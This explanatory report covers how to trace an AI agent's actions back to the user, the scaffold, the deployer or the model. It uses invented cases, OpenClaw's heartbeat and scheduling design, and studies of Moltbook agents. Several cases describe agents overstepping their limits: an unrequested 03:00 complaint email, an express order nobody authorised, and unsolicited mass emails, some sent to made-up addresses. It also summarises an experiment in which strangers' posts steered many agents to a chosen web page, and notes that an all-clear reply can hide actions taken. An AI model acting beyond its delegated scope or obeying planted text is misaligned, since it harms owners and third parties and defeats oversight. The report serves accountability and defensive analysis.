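# Who initiated it? Attributing an AI agent's actions to its user, its scaffold or its model

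## What it means to initiate an action when an agent runs on a timer

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions such as sending email, running programs and placing orders. Early agents started work only when somebody typed a request. Many now also start in response to timers, outside events and task lists they wrote themselves, often while nobody is watching. Attributing an agent's action means finding out what triggered it, which people and software shaped it, and who is accountable for the result. Investigators have to work this out after an incident, and engineers have to consider it earlier, when they decide what an agent's logs should record.

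In an invented case, a joinery with six staff runs an agent to help with paperwork. Dana, the office manager, once added a single line to the agent's checklist file, "Keep an eye on the accounts inbox." At 03:00 on a Tuesday, a timer starts the agent. It finds a timber supplier's reminder about an overdue invoice in the inbox, and a delivery note in a folder showing that the order arrived two boards short. By 03:02 it has emailed the supplier from the joinery's address, complaining rather sharply about the delivery. Everyone at the joinery is asleep, and nobody there has asked for a complaint.

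### The parties behind one email

Five parties contributed to the action. The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the software that calls the model, feeds it text, runs its tools and stores its memory.

| Party | In the invoice case | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| User: the person whose request or standing instruction the agent should serve | Dana | One vague line, which the scaffold feeds to the model on every run (a standing instruction) |
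| Deployer: whoever installs the agent, gives it credentials and keeps it running | The joinery | A mailbox login that could send as well as read, and a timer left on |
| Scaffold developer | The project that publishes the scaffold | The timer, its interval, the text it sends, and the code that carries out the model's requests |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Trained habits, such as a readiness to spot a discrepancy and do something about it |
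| Model: the trained network that reads text and produces the next text or tool call | The network itself | The complaint: its recipient, its argument, its tone, and the fact that it went out at all |

The scaffold developer's part is easy to overlook because nobody at the joinery sees it. Suppose the joinery uses OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own machines. Its heartbeat is a recurring timer that wakes the agent and prompts it to look for something to do. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login. The default heartbeat text instructs the model to follow the checklist strictly, not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply with a fixed all-clear code if nothing needs attention. But *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces an OpenClaw workspace file with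 the heading "Heartbeats - Be Proactive!", which instructs the model to use heartbeats productively and not to give the all-clear every time. A model that reads both texts at 03:00 has one instruction to follow the checklist strictly and another to be proactive, neither of which Dana wrote.

Other writers divide the parties differently. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes a model developer, a system deployer and a user. Its system deployer both builds and operates the software around the model, so the scaffold's publisher and the joinery would both fall under that label. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. It distinguishes an owner, a provider (the model developer)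 and non-owners, and its owner roughly combines Dana and the joinery. For the 03:00 email, it is useful to keep all the parties separate, since Dana never touched the mailbox settings and the scaffold's publisher has never heard of the joinery.

### Why every action follows a prompt

A language model is a very large file of numbers, and computation starts only when the scaffold sends it text. For each call, the scaffold puts together the standing instructions, any stored memory, the conversation so far and any new input. The model processes this text and produces more, which may be ordinary words or a tool call, a structured request such as "send this message to this address". Computation then stops. The scaffold carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

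The model itself retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its main interface as stateless, so the caller sends the full conversation each time, and earlier turns labeled as the model's need not have come from it. An optional feature, still in beta, stores the conversation until five minutes after the last request. Even then, the model computes nothing until a new request arrives.

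The invoice email took five calls:

1. The timer fires and the scaffold sends the heartbeat text. The model returns a request to list the inbox.
2. The scaffold sends the list. The model returns a request to open the supplier's reminder.
3. The scaffold sends the reminder. The model returns a request to find the delivery note.
4. The scaffold sends the note. The model returns a request to send an email, complete with the complaint.
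5. The scaffold sends the email and reports success. The model returns a closing line, and the run ends.

No person wrote any of the five prompts that night, and four of them exist only because the model's previous output contained a request.

The complaint did follow a prompt, but so does every output of a language model, whether or not anybody wanted it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the heartbeat text goes to the model "verbatim as the user message", where Dana's words would go if she were at her desk. The raw transcript would therefore show a user message at 03:00 that no user sent, so the safety claim "it only acts when prompted" does not mean that the agent acts only when a person asks it to.

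### Four questions inside one

"Who initiated it?" combines four questions: what started the agent running, who or what chose the action, who allowed it, and who is responsible for it. All four usually have the same answer when a person writes a letter of complaint, but each has a different answer in the case of the invoice email.

A timer was the trigger, meaning the event that caused the scaffold to call the model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) observes that most agents still start from outside, in response to a request, an event, a command, a schedule or a tool result. That leaves open what Ferreira calls the activation problem, which is whether anything should happen now at all, and in what form. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how scaffolds commonly handle it. A schedule fixes when a run starts, an objective fixes the result to pursue, a verifier tests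 that result, and stopping rules determine what follows. At the joinery, only the schedule was precise, and the instruction to "keep an eye on" something specified hardly any result.

The model chose the act, in the sense that its output settled which of several possible courses the scaffold then carried out. This doesn't imply that the model wanted anything. Initiative is the choice that this action, rather than another or none, should happen now. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source agent projects and found that code creates the occasion, through a timer, an idle period or a threshold of silence, and the model determines what happens next. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending, and after a scheduled wake-up her agent looked up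 the school's website. She knew that "waking him up was programmed" but still credited the agent with choosing what to do. Her account shows how the episode felt to her (nine of the ten regarded their agents as romantic partners), but it can't establish what went on inside the model. The code is stronger evidence, although Feng and colleagues read the programs without running them.

A sharper test comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*. They compare an act with the task specification, meaning whatever the current request or preset rule lays down. The act is proactive if it meets four conditions:

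- The system itself introduces something the specification does not entail, such as a new subgoal, a moment to act or a commitment to an outside action.
- Silence, or some other course, was open to it.
- It selected the act from its beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences.
- The objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task.

Choosing the wording of something already requested does not count as initiative. Under this definition, a timer that sends a reminder Dana wrote in advance takes no initiative, even though the message arrives unprompted. The complaint seems different because watching an inbox does not entail writing to a supplier, and the agent could have used the all-clear code instead. The conditions about beliefs and objectives are much harder to check from a log, so an investigator will probably have to rely on the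 other two.

Scaffolds vary in how much they leave to the model. In dylan-heartbeat, one of the twelve projects that Feng and colleagues read, the model has to output an explicit no-action marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes straight to the user's phone. Sentient, another of the twelve, holds notifications during quiet hours whatever the model proposes. With a similar check on the joinery's outgoing mail, the model would have made the same choice, but the complaint would have stayed in a drafts folder until morning and not woken the supplier.

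Nobody authorised the agent to send the complaint. Dana's instruction covered only watching the inbox, although the login the joinery provided also let the agent send mail. Delegated scope is what the user or deployer has allowed, even if the credentials allow more, so the email fell outside it. Tang and colleagues keep permission in a ledger, separate from the instruction and from the system's guesses about what the user would like. The ledger records authorised objects, purposes, actions and expiry, and it changes only on verified consent, a verified change of scope or a verified revocation. If Dana had let last week's odd email pass without comment, that would have authorised nothing. Ferreira distinguishes the mandate, which is the authority to act on somebody's behalf, from ownership, which is the practical power to keep the agent running or shut it down. A vendor may hold one and its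 customer the other, and withdrawing the mandate would not stop the timer.

The joinery is the natural first candidate for responsibility, since the email went out from its address through a login it supplied. But the other parties may share responsibility. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The model developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person, company or other legal entity, and not just the AI system, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Shapira and colleagues describe a real incident in their laboratory, in which an agent wrecked its owner's email setup at a non-owner's request. They list five candidates for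 responsibility and leave the question open.

Identifying the cause does not settle who is responsible either. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tie a party's share of responsibility to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, but only where a reasonably informed party in that role could have foreseen it. Without the scaffold developer's timer there would have been no email at 03:00, but it is less clear whether that developer could have foreseen a quarrel over two boards.

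### The same confusion in a real case

The joinery is invented, but businesses of this kind exist. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays an anecdote that an agent running a café for the company Andon Labs ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

A closer match to the unwanted email happened on Christmas Day 2025. Sage, a non-profit, runs AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models work for hours a day towards a goal that Sage sets. That day's goal was "Do random acts of kindness." The agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to send thank-you emails. It picked Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, as its third recipient, found his address in a public code commit and sent him six paragraphs of thanks, which made him furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of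 kindness”*, reconstructed the sequence from transcripts on the project's website.

The email was signed with the model's name, and Willison came across a few people raging at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. They had confused what chose to send the email with who was responsible for it. Sage had set the goal, supplied the mail accounts and, up to then, given no instruction against writing to strangers. Its co-creator Adam Binksmith replied publicly that the team had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email and should probably have done so sooner. It would be hard for Sage to argue that the email was unforeseeable, because a month earlier the project had published an account of about 300 emails that its agents had addressed to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of them to addresses the agents had made up.

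### Why chatbots seldom raised the question

When chatbots replied once per message, a person triggered each reply by typing. The same person had set the task, wanted the reply and read it before anything happened in the world. If a rude email written by a chatbot reached a supplier, somebody had copied it out and sent it. People argued over what chatbots wrote and how much of the blame belonged to the developer, but hardly anyone had reason to ask who had started the exchange. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues defined the user as the party who initiates the agent and gives it its goals. That definition works well for their example, a scheduling assistant that a customer opens and instructs, but it fits Dana badly.

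Shapira and colleagues report that in early 2026 people still initiated most of their agents' actions, and that the agents rarely used timers to advance a project unless someone told them to. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs (stored instructions that run at set times) often failed to fire during the study, which may partly explain this result, so it is weak evidence about agents whose timers work.

In a case like the joinery's, it is best to start with the trigger, because it is a matter of fact and the other answers depend on it. If logs are missing, outside behaviour has to serve as evidence. The delegated scope comes next, since an act that somebody plainly authorised needs much less analysis. The next step is to separate what the user, the scaffold and the model each contributed to the choice, followed by responsibility among the people and companies involved, the force of any contract the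 agent made, and liability for harm. A designer works in the opposite direction, starting with records and credentials, to produce an action trace, a linked record that runs from the outside effect back to the trigger and to whoever wrote the instruction. Such a trace could have given Dana her answer before the supplier rang. The safety claim about prompting comes last, because testing it requires knowing where an agent's prompts come from.

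## Tracing an action back to what set it off

Dana can work backwards from the sent email to find out why the agent complained to the timber supplier. It helps to know first the order in which the steps happen and who wrote each piece of text that the scaffold sends to the model.

### One heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw changed its heartbeat in the second half of 2026. In the earlier design, the checklist was a file named HEARTBEAT.md in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's documentation of that design and *Autonomous Behavior*, a walkthrough of the source code, together give this order:

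1. The timer comes due. The scaffold holds the wake-up for a quarter of a second and merges it with any others that arrive.
2. The scaffold checks whether it may run now. It skips the beat outside any active hours the deployer has set, and postpones it while a user's message or a scheduled job is waiting. By default there are no active hours, so 03:00 counts like any other time.
3. The scaffold reads HEARTBEAT.md. If the file holds only blank lines, headings or comments, the beat ends here without a call to the model.
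4. The scaffold builds the prompt. Any queued events come first (short notices that other programs have left since the last run), and the heartbeat text follows.
5. The scaffold calls the model, by default inside the agent's main conversation, so the earlier chat goes along too.
6. The model returns a tool call, which the scaffold carries out before calling again, or a closing reply.
7. If the closing reply starts or ends with the all-clear code and has at most 300 other characters, the scaffold discards it. Otherwise the scaffold delivers it to the chat the deployer has chosen. The default is no chat at all.

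The two accounts differ on what happens when the checklist file is missing. *Autonomous Behavior* says the scaffold skips the heartbeat, while OpenClaw's documentation says the heartbeat runs anyway and the model decides what to do. They may describe different releases, so an investigator should check the installed release. This matters because a run without a checklist may contain no instructions from the user except any left in the old chat.

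An all-clear doesn't prove that nothing happened. The scaffold looks for the code in the closing reply, which comes after any tool calls, so an agent could email a supplier and then report that nothing needs attention. OpenClaw's chat windows also hide heartbeat prompts and bare all-clears. The documentation says the underlying transcript can still contain them, but *Autonomous Behavior* reports that the scaffold removes those turns from the transcript too. The mail server's log is a safer place to start.

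At 03:00 on that Tuesday, the model could have received text from all of these authors:

| Text | Author |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat prompt, and a section on heartbeats in the system prompt (the background instructions for the whole conversation) | The scaffold developer, unless the deployer replaced or removed it |
| Checklist in HEARTBEAT.md | Dana, or the model if she asked it to edit the file |
| Other workspace files, such as general instructions and memory | The scaffold developer's templates, with changes by Dana and by the model |
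| Queued events | Whoever runs the program that sent them |
| Earlier conversation | Dana and the model |
| The reminder and the delivery note, once the agent opened them | The supplier |

The files need the most care. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several of these agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* says the agent can read, edit and extend any of the plain-text files that shape its behaviour, so a checklist in Dana's workspace may include text that the agent wrote. The blank checklist, OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, contains only comments, so the model gets no heartbeat calls until somebody adds a task.

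In the newest design, the heartbeat is an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates it once, and each run waits until the agent is idle. Each job can carry a private note, called its scratch, which the scaffold adds to the prompt. The agent can rewrite only the scratch of the job it is currently running. The upgrade tool copies the old checklist across from HEARTBEAT.md and archives the file. The scaffold ignores HEARTBEAT.md from then on, so a new file with that name has no effect on the agent, even if its contents seem to explain what the agent did.

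### Other ways a run can start

A scheduled job has its own text and a set time to run. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler is part of the Gateway, the background program that keeps the agent running, rather than the model. When a job comes due, the scaffold usually opens a conversation with the job's text, so tracing the action means finding out who wrote the job. The new run does not inherit the state of the conversation in which the job was created, so only the job's own record can link the two.

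Run times also need to be read with a little caution. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a stagger of up to five minutes for recurring jobs set for the top of the hour, and the scheduler delays some overdue jobs after a restart. A person can also start a job by hand, which bypasses any condition script that would normally have held it back. Some jobs never call the model. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, which covers the earlier design, includes jobs that run a fixed command, and their effects trace directly to whoever wrote the command.

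When an outside event sets off an agent, the message it receives comes partly from the deployer and partly from a stranger. A webhook, for example, is a web address that another program calls to report that something has happened. The deployer writes a template such as "New delivery notice:", and the scaffold adds whatever the other program sent. Similarly, a merged change in a GitHub repository can start a saved prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

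The labels in a log can hide events of this kind. *Autonomous Behavior* describes code in which webhooks, finished commands and voice notes from a paired phone all wake the agent through the heartbeat mechanism, and one type of webhook creates a short-lived scheduled job. A run labelled "heartbeat" may therefore have begun with a web request from another company. Queued events are also added to the start of the next prompt, even if it is a person's message. If Dana types "morning", the model may receive it after a delivery alert, and the agent may act on the alert. The queue holds at most 20 events per conversation and exists only in memory, so a restart erases it.

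An instruction can also stay inactive until a conversation raises its subject. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* gives the example of an instruction to ask about rollback when Alice mentions a launch. A message starts that run, but the instruction behind the agent's question may be months old.

In 2023 Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short program that worked through a queue of tasks in a loop. A person supplied an objective and a first task. On each pass, the program had a model carry out the first task in the queue, then called the model again to propose new tasks based on the result, and a third time to reorder the queue. After the first pass, the model had written nearly every task in the queue. Tracing the fortieth task meant finding the result that prompted it, then the task that produced that result, and so on back to the person's objective, which might be a single sentence.

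When a subagent acts, the chain runs back through other model calls instead of a list. The main agent hands part of its work to the subagent, and its model writes the subagent's opening message. Since a release in May 2026, OpenClaw has by default given subagents only two of the workspace files, those with general instructions and notes on tools. They don't get the files about the user, the agent's memory or the heartbeat checklist. This keeps private material out of delegated work, but it also means that a subagent's transcript may not contain anything Dana wrote. An investigator has to find the call in which the main agent started the subagent, and read the main agent's conversation too.

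### Agents that write their own schedules

By late 2026, several products let the model create or change the timers that will later wake it. In the simplest example, described in Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, a person's configuration tells the agent to check a code repository every 15 minutes and report whether it has changed. The agent then calls a tool to create the schedule and gives it a prompt that the model wrote. The prompt stays close to the person's wording in this case, but from then on the agent receives the model's version every 15 minutes.

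Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a tool for creating, pausing, editing and removing jobs when somebody asks in plain language. It also has a heartbeat command. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the command's recurring text enters the conversation as a plain user message, as it does in OpenClaw.

Anthropic's Claude Tag, in public beta, works inside Slack channels. Anyone in a channel can ask it to post a summary every Friday or to watch for a topic, and it sets up what Anthropic calls a routine. The routine uses the channel's connections and runs at most once an hour. People in the channel can change its schedule or stop it by asking.

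OpenClaw gives its agent the largest role in scheduling. The agent can notice that somebody keeps asking for the same thing and offer to schedule it. The offer restates the task and timing in plain words, and the agent creates the job only after the person confirms, then runs it once as a test. If the job allows it, the agent can also propose during each run when the next check should happen, and the scaffold silently adjusts the proposal to fit the job's limits. In a loop started from chat without an interval, the agent can choose to wait between one minute and one hour before the next run. So a person may have approved the job while the model chose exactly when it ran.

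In these examples a person asks for the schedule or agrees to it. An experimental OpenClaw feature called inferred commitments skipped that step, picking likely follow-ups out of ordinary conversations and delivering them through the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the project removed the feature in version 2026.8.1, and the upgrade discards the stored commitments. Anyone investigating an odd follow-up from an older installation should copy the database before upgrading.

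### The trace, in order

The backward trace works for all these triggers. Here, a run is everything from one wake-up to the agent's closing reply, and a turn is the model's output from a single call within the run.

1. Start with the outside effect, such as an email or an order, and note its time and any identifying number.
2. Find the tool call that produced it. If there is none, check whether a person used the same login or a fixed command ran without the model.
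3. Find the model turn that contained the tool call.
4. Go back to the message that opened the run, and keep the tool results in between.
5. Split the opening message into its pieces and name the author of each. Ignore the "user" label, since the scaffold puts it on timer text as well.
6. Find the piece of text that the action responds to. Look through the tool results as well as the opening message, because an email or web page that the agent read halfway through a run may have supplied the idea.
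7. If that text came from a schedule or a stored file, find out who created it and who last changed it.
8. If the agent wrote it, find the turn in which it did so, and repeat from step 4.
9. Stop at words that a person wrote. Record the words, the person and the date.

Step 7 requires two names because they often differ. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, an authenticated owner or administrator can tell the agent to change any job, and the job keeps its original creator's name. The Gateway's management log records the change. Anyone who checks only the creator field could blame the creator for an instruction that person never saw.

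Several of OpenClaw's defaults can make an action hard to trace. OpenClaw keeps finished runs in its history for seven days and deletes the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours. One-off jobs normally delete themselves after they succeed, and an isolated run can have permission to remove its own job. A condition script leaves no run history if it finds no reason to wake the agent. Even if nobody hid anything, an investigator who starts two weeks after an incident may find little beyond its effects.

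### A job between the user and the act

Suppose the joinery has upgraded to the newer OpenClaw and exports its logs to separate storage. On Wednesday 4 November 2026, a hinge supplier sends an invoice that includes £85 for express delivery. Dana doesn't remember ordering it. Read backwards, the records show this:

| Time | What the record shows | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 4 Nov, 07:32 | The supplier's mail server receives a request for express delivery | The model |
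| Wed 4 Nov, 07:31 | The agent opens a dispatch notice saying the hinges will be two days late | The supplier |
| Wed 4 Nov, 07:30 | A job opens the run with "Check the Mill Lane deliveries and chase anything late." | The model |
| Wed 4 Nov, 07:30 | The job's scratch adds "Hinges late again. If they slip once more, get express." | The model |
| Tue 20 Oct, 07:33 | An earlier run of the same job writes that scratch note | The model |
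| Thu 8 Oct, 14:12 | The agent creates the job after telling Dana it will check deliveries each weekday morning; she replies "great" | The model, with Dana's reply |
| Thu 8 Oct, 14:10 | "Make sure the Mill Lane kitchen doesn't run late." | Dana |

The trace splits at 07:30 because the run started with two pieces of text. One was the job's instruction to chase late deliveries, which would account for a polite query. Only the other, the scratch note, mentions express delivery, so the trace must follow the note back to the run on 20 October. The job started that run too, which leads back to the chat on 8 October and to Dana's sentence.

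The model set up a daily check in response to Dana's wish about a kitchen and, twelve days later, responded to a late delivery by planning to pay for a faster one. Dana had agreed to the daily check but had never seen the plan. Somebody who stopped at the first 07:30 record would report that a timer started the action, while somebody who skipped to the last row would report that Dana asked for it. Both reports would be partly true, but they would leave out the model's decisions.

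Without the exported logs, OpenClaw's run history would have dropped the run of 20 October a week before the order went out. The scratch note would still have been there on 4 November, but nothing in the run history would have shown when or why the agent wrote it.

### Why the trace always reaches a person

Step 8 can send an investigator round the loop many times, but not indefinitely. The text that opened a run came from a person, from software that a person set up, or from the model during an earlier run. Each trip round the loop therefore moves to an earlier run, and the number of runs is finite. The agent's first run can't have started from text the agent wrote, because it hadn't written any. Somebody installed it and switched it on. If another agent installed it, the same argument applies to that agent.

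"A human set this in motion" is true of every agent's actions, however independently the agent behaves, so it is nearly useless for telling cases apart. It is true both of a reminder that Dana wrote word for word and of an express order that she had never heard of. A defence or an accusation that rests on a person being somewhere in the chain therefore establishes very little.

More depends on how specific the person's words were. One practical test is to list the main features of the act (whether to do anything, what to do, to whom, when, at what cost) and count how many the person specified. The person who configured Docker's repository check specified nearly all of them. Dana's sentence about Mill Lane specified only which project mattered. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends that permanent instructions state what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs a person's approval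 and when it should stop and ask. Its example is a finance routine that alerts the owner to any single item above $500, and it warns against starting with broad grants such as "do whatever you think is best". If a chain ends in a grant like that, an investigator learns who gave the permission but hardly anything about who chose the act.

An instruction can be specific and still be out of date. "Pay Hallam £400 on the first of each month" remains specific long after Hallam has finished the job. An old instruction may still be a good one, so the trace should also cover what has changed since it was given and whether anyone was in a position to notice. In Claude Tag, for example, a channel's routines keep running after the person who set them up leaves the channel or loses their Slack account, though anyone still in the channel can switch them off. The trace then ends at someone who may no longer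 work for the company. Approvals can also go out of date. In OpenClaw, answering "Always allow" when a job requests approval to run a command lets later runs go ahead without a new approval.

The trace can also end at someone other than the user. Setup creates the Proactive check, which runs even if nobody ever writes a scratch note. An action from such a run may trace back to whoever installed the software and to the developers who wrote its default prompt, none of whom asked for anything in particular.

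### When the instruction comes from a stranger

Step 6 sometimes traces an action to text from an outsider. Most such text is only information. The timber supplier asked for payment in its reminder email, and the agent sent a complaint, so the supplier did not initiate the complaint even though its email prompted it. But when the agent does what an outsider asks in the text, the outsider has chosen the act, and the owner has only provided the occasion for it.

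Some agents fetch such text on a timer. Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. Owners connect an agent by installing instructions that tell it to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a routine that runs every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a second file of instructions from Moltbook's website, follows it, and reads recent posts. The owner agreed to this once, at installation, but what the agent does on each visit depends on Moltbook's operators, who write the downloaded file, and on strangers, who write the posts.

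Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test of how far a stranger's influence over agents reaches. Researchers at the security company published posts that led agents to visit a web page the researchers controlled, which only recorded the visit. In less than a week, the page logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, 468 of them in the United States. The researchers point out that somebody else could have asked the agents to do something worse.

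The figure of 1,000 counts addresses, so it only approximates the number of agents. Several agents can share an address, one agent can change its address, and a curious person could have opened the link. Zenity Labs refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them, so the success rate is unknown. The experiment does show that an outsider with no access to anyone's machine could make many agents act within days, without asking their owners.

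For any one of those visits, the owner's log would show a heartbeat as the trigger. The trace would run from the web request to a tool call, then to a post among the tool results, and from there to Zenity. Zenity chose the act, and the model complied. On the owner's side, the trace would end at the decision to join Moltbook, which exposed the agent to the post but included no request to visit that page.

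The trace can also pass through other people's agents. Zenity found that some agents republished variations of its posts. An agent that acted on one of these copies would be following text written by another person's model, and the records leading back to Zenity would be on that person's computer. A post under an agent's name can also originate with its owner, who may dictate it word for word or have the agent publish at fixed intervals. Zenity suspects that this explains much of the spam on Moltbook. When nobody has the logs, the timing of an account's posts offers some evidence of whether the owner or the agent initiated them.

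Remote instructions can also change without notice. Moltbook's operators can edit their file at any time, so someone who downloads it a week after an incident may not see the instructions the agent followed. The copy the agent read is in the transcript of that run, if the scaffold kept it.

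## Inferring initiative from outside when there are no logs

The timber supplier that received the joinery's complaint can't open the joinery's logs, but it knows whose mailbox the email came from. People who encounter agents on public websites often know less, because the account may have an invented name and its owner may never come forward. The remaining evidence is the times at which the account acts, the platform's data about its owner, any published instruction files, and anything the deployer later discloses.

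### What accounts and instruction files reveal

Account data can connect an agent to an owner. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet and used it to count the people behind the site's agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agent credentials, so one person could own many agents that appear independent. In the separate dataset behind *MoltGraph* (2026), the handle of Moltbook's creator on the social network X had 2,328 agents, and no other handle had more than four.

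Ownership narrows down who might be responsible for an agent, but the owner may not have asked for a given post. For a time, outsiders could also write to Moltbook's open database as well as read it, so a post under an agent's name might have come from a stranger. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli, who wrote that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

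A website's operator can see more than its readers can. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares six web agents by the timing of their requests, their network signals and their behaviour in the browser. Claude's requests were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow but even, and ChatGPT's were the most variable. Such patterns may identify the product, but they can't identify the customer who gave it the task.

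Published instruction files can help identify who or what initiated an action when many agents follow the same file. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes within 40 days. Around 1 March, for example, the file that agents fetch on each visit gained a line telling them not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%. If thousands of agents change their behaviour when a shared file changes, the file is a better explanation than thousands of separate decisions by their owners.

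These before-and-after comparisons can mislead when overall activity also changes. After a rule of 14 February banned cryptocurrency promotion in Moltbook's main community, the number of such posts fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because agents were posting less about everything.

### Measuring how regular an account is

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence on individual accounts. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the gaps less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Li excluded comments, since agents often comment in reaction to others, and required at least five posts (four gaps) per account.

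Here are two invented accounts that each posted five times in 16 hours:

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| 0.1, 0.2, 14.7, 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

For the second account, the gaps differ from the mean by 3.9, 3.8, 10.7 and 3.0 hours. The squares of those differences average about 38.3, the square root of that is 6.2, and dividing by 4.0 gives 1.5. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives 1.8 and the same reading.)

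Li's data covered 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first two weeks, and 9,838 of them had posted often enough to classify. Li read the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between. Li also looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a crab-themed religion, Crustafarianism. None of the six started with a clearly regular account, and Li concluded that people had driven most of the spectacle.

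The study had no ground-truth labels. Li didn't know of any accounts that a person had definitely prompted or definitely left alone, so Li couldn't calculate how often the method is wrong and needed another way to check it.

One possible check on timing was whether it agreed with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language or a throwaway owner account. Li wrote in the abstract of the paper's first version, dated 7 February, that timing "converges with independent content, ownership, and network indicators". The 12 February version, which used more data and a revised calculation, found no association between timing and either content or ownership. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

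Li interprets the result as a sign that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. That could be true, since an owner can schedule adverts as easily as send them by hand. But the same result would appear if timing had very little to do with human involvement, so it can't count as support for the method. Li accepts that the main validation has to come from elsewhere.

### The shutdown as a test

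Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach and came back, according to Li, about 44 hours later with every agent's login reset. Li treated this as a natural experiment because the interruption should affect human-operated and autonomous accounts differently. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that human-operated agents had returned first, which would confirm that CoV, the measure of timing irregularity, can indicate human operation.

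After the reset, a person had to log every agent back in, including the regular ones, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention. It doesn't show that the owner directed the agent's posts, because an owner can check on an agent every hour and never tell it what to post.

The numbers are also questionable. The overall figure of 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports for the same group elsewhere in the paper. The 87.7% already appears in the abstract of 7 February, before Li revised the calculation, so it and the 36.9% may be left over from the earlier version. In another passage, Li attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents coming back before their owners did, which is the opposite explanation.

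Li's printed restart date is probably a day late. Li puts the shutdown at 17:35 on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, a gap of about 68 hours. But Li's data include comments from 2 February, and a restart at the same time that day would make the gap about 44 hours, close to the 41.7 hours that Eziz (2026) found in a separate archive in *Fast Response or Silence*. If Li's analysis used the printed date, its "first six hours" began a full day after agents could return.

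The shutdown also distorts the measure it is supposed to validate. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after. The 19 gaps between its posts have a mean of 6.1 hours and a standard deviation of 8.9, so its CoV is about 1.5. The agent would therefore be classified as "human-influenced", even if its owner only logged it back in. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the outage.

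A change in Moltbook's instructions would have had a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied, Moltbook's instruction file changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed the file exactly and posted on every visit, for five days at each setting, would have a CoV of about 1.2.

Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The idea behind it could still be sound, but the 54.8% is only the share of accounts with uneven gaps between posts. Nobody knows how many of those accounts had a person behind their posts.

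### What timing can and cannot settle

Responding to Li, Lewis (2026) accepts in *Autoreflection* that posting on the exact hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, is the work of a machine, but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove that a human wrote the posts. Agents also act off-schedule when somebody mentions them, when a webhook fires, when a site makes them wait and retry, or when the owner's laptop shuts down.

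An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. If it wakes every four hours but posts at random on half of those occasions, its CoV is about 0.7 (the square root of the share it skips), which puts it in Li's ambiguous middle group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The more often an agent chooses not to post, the less likely the method is to classify it as autonomous, even though the method is meant to detect such choices.

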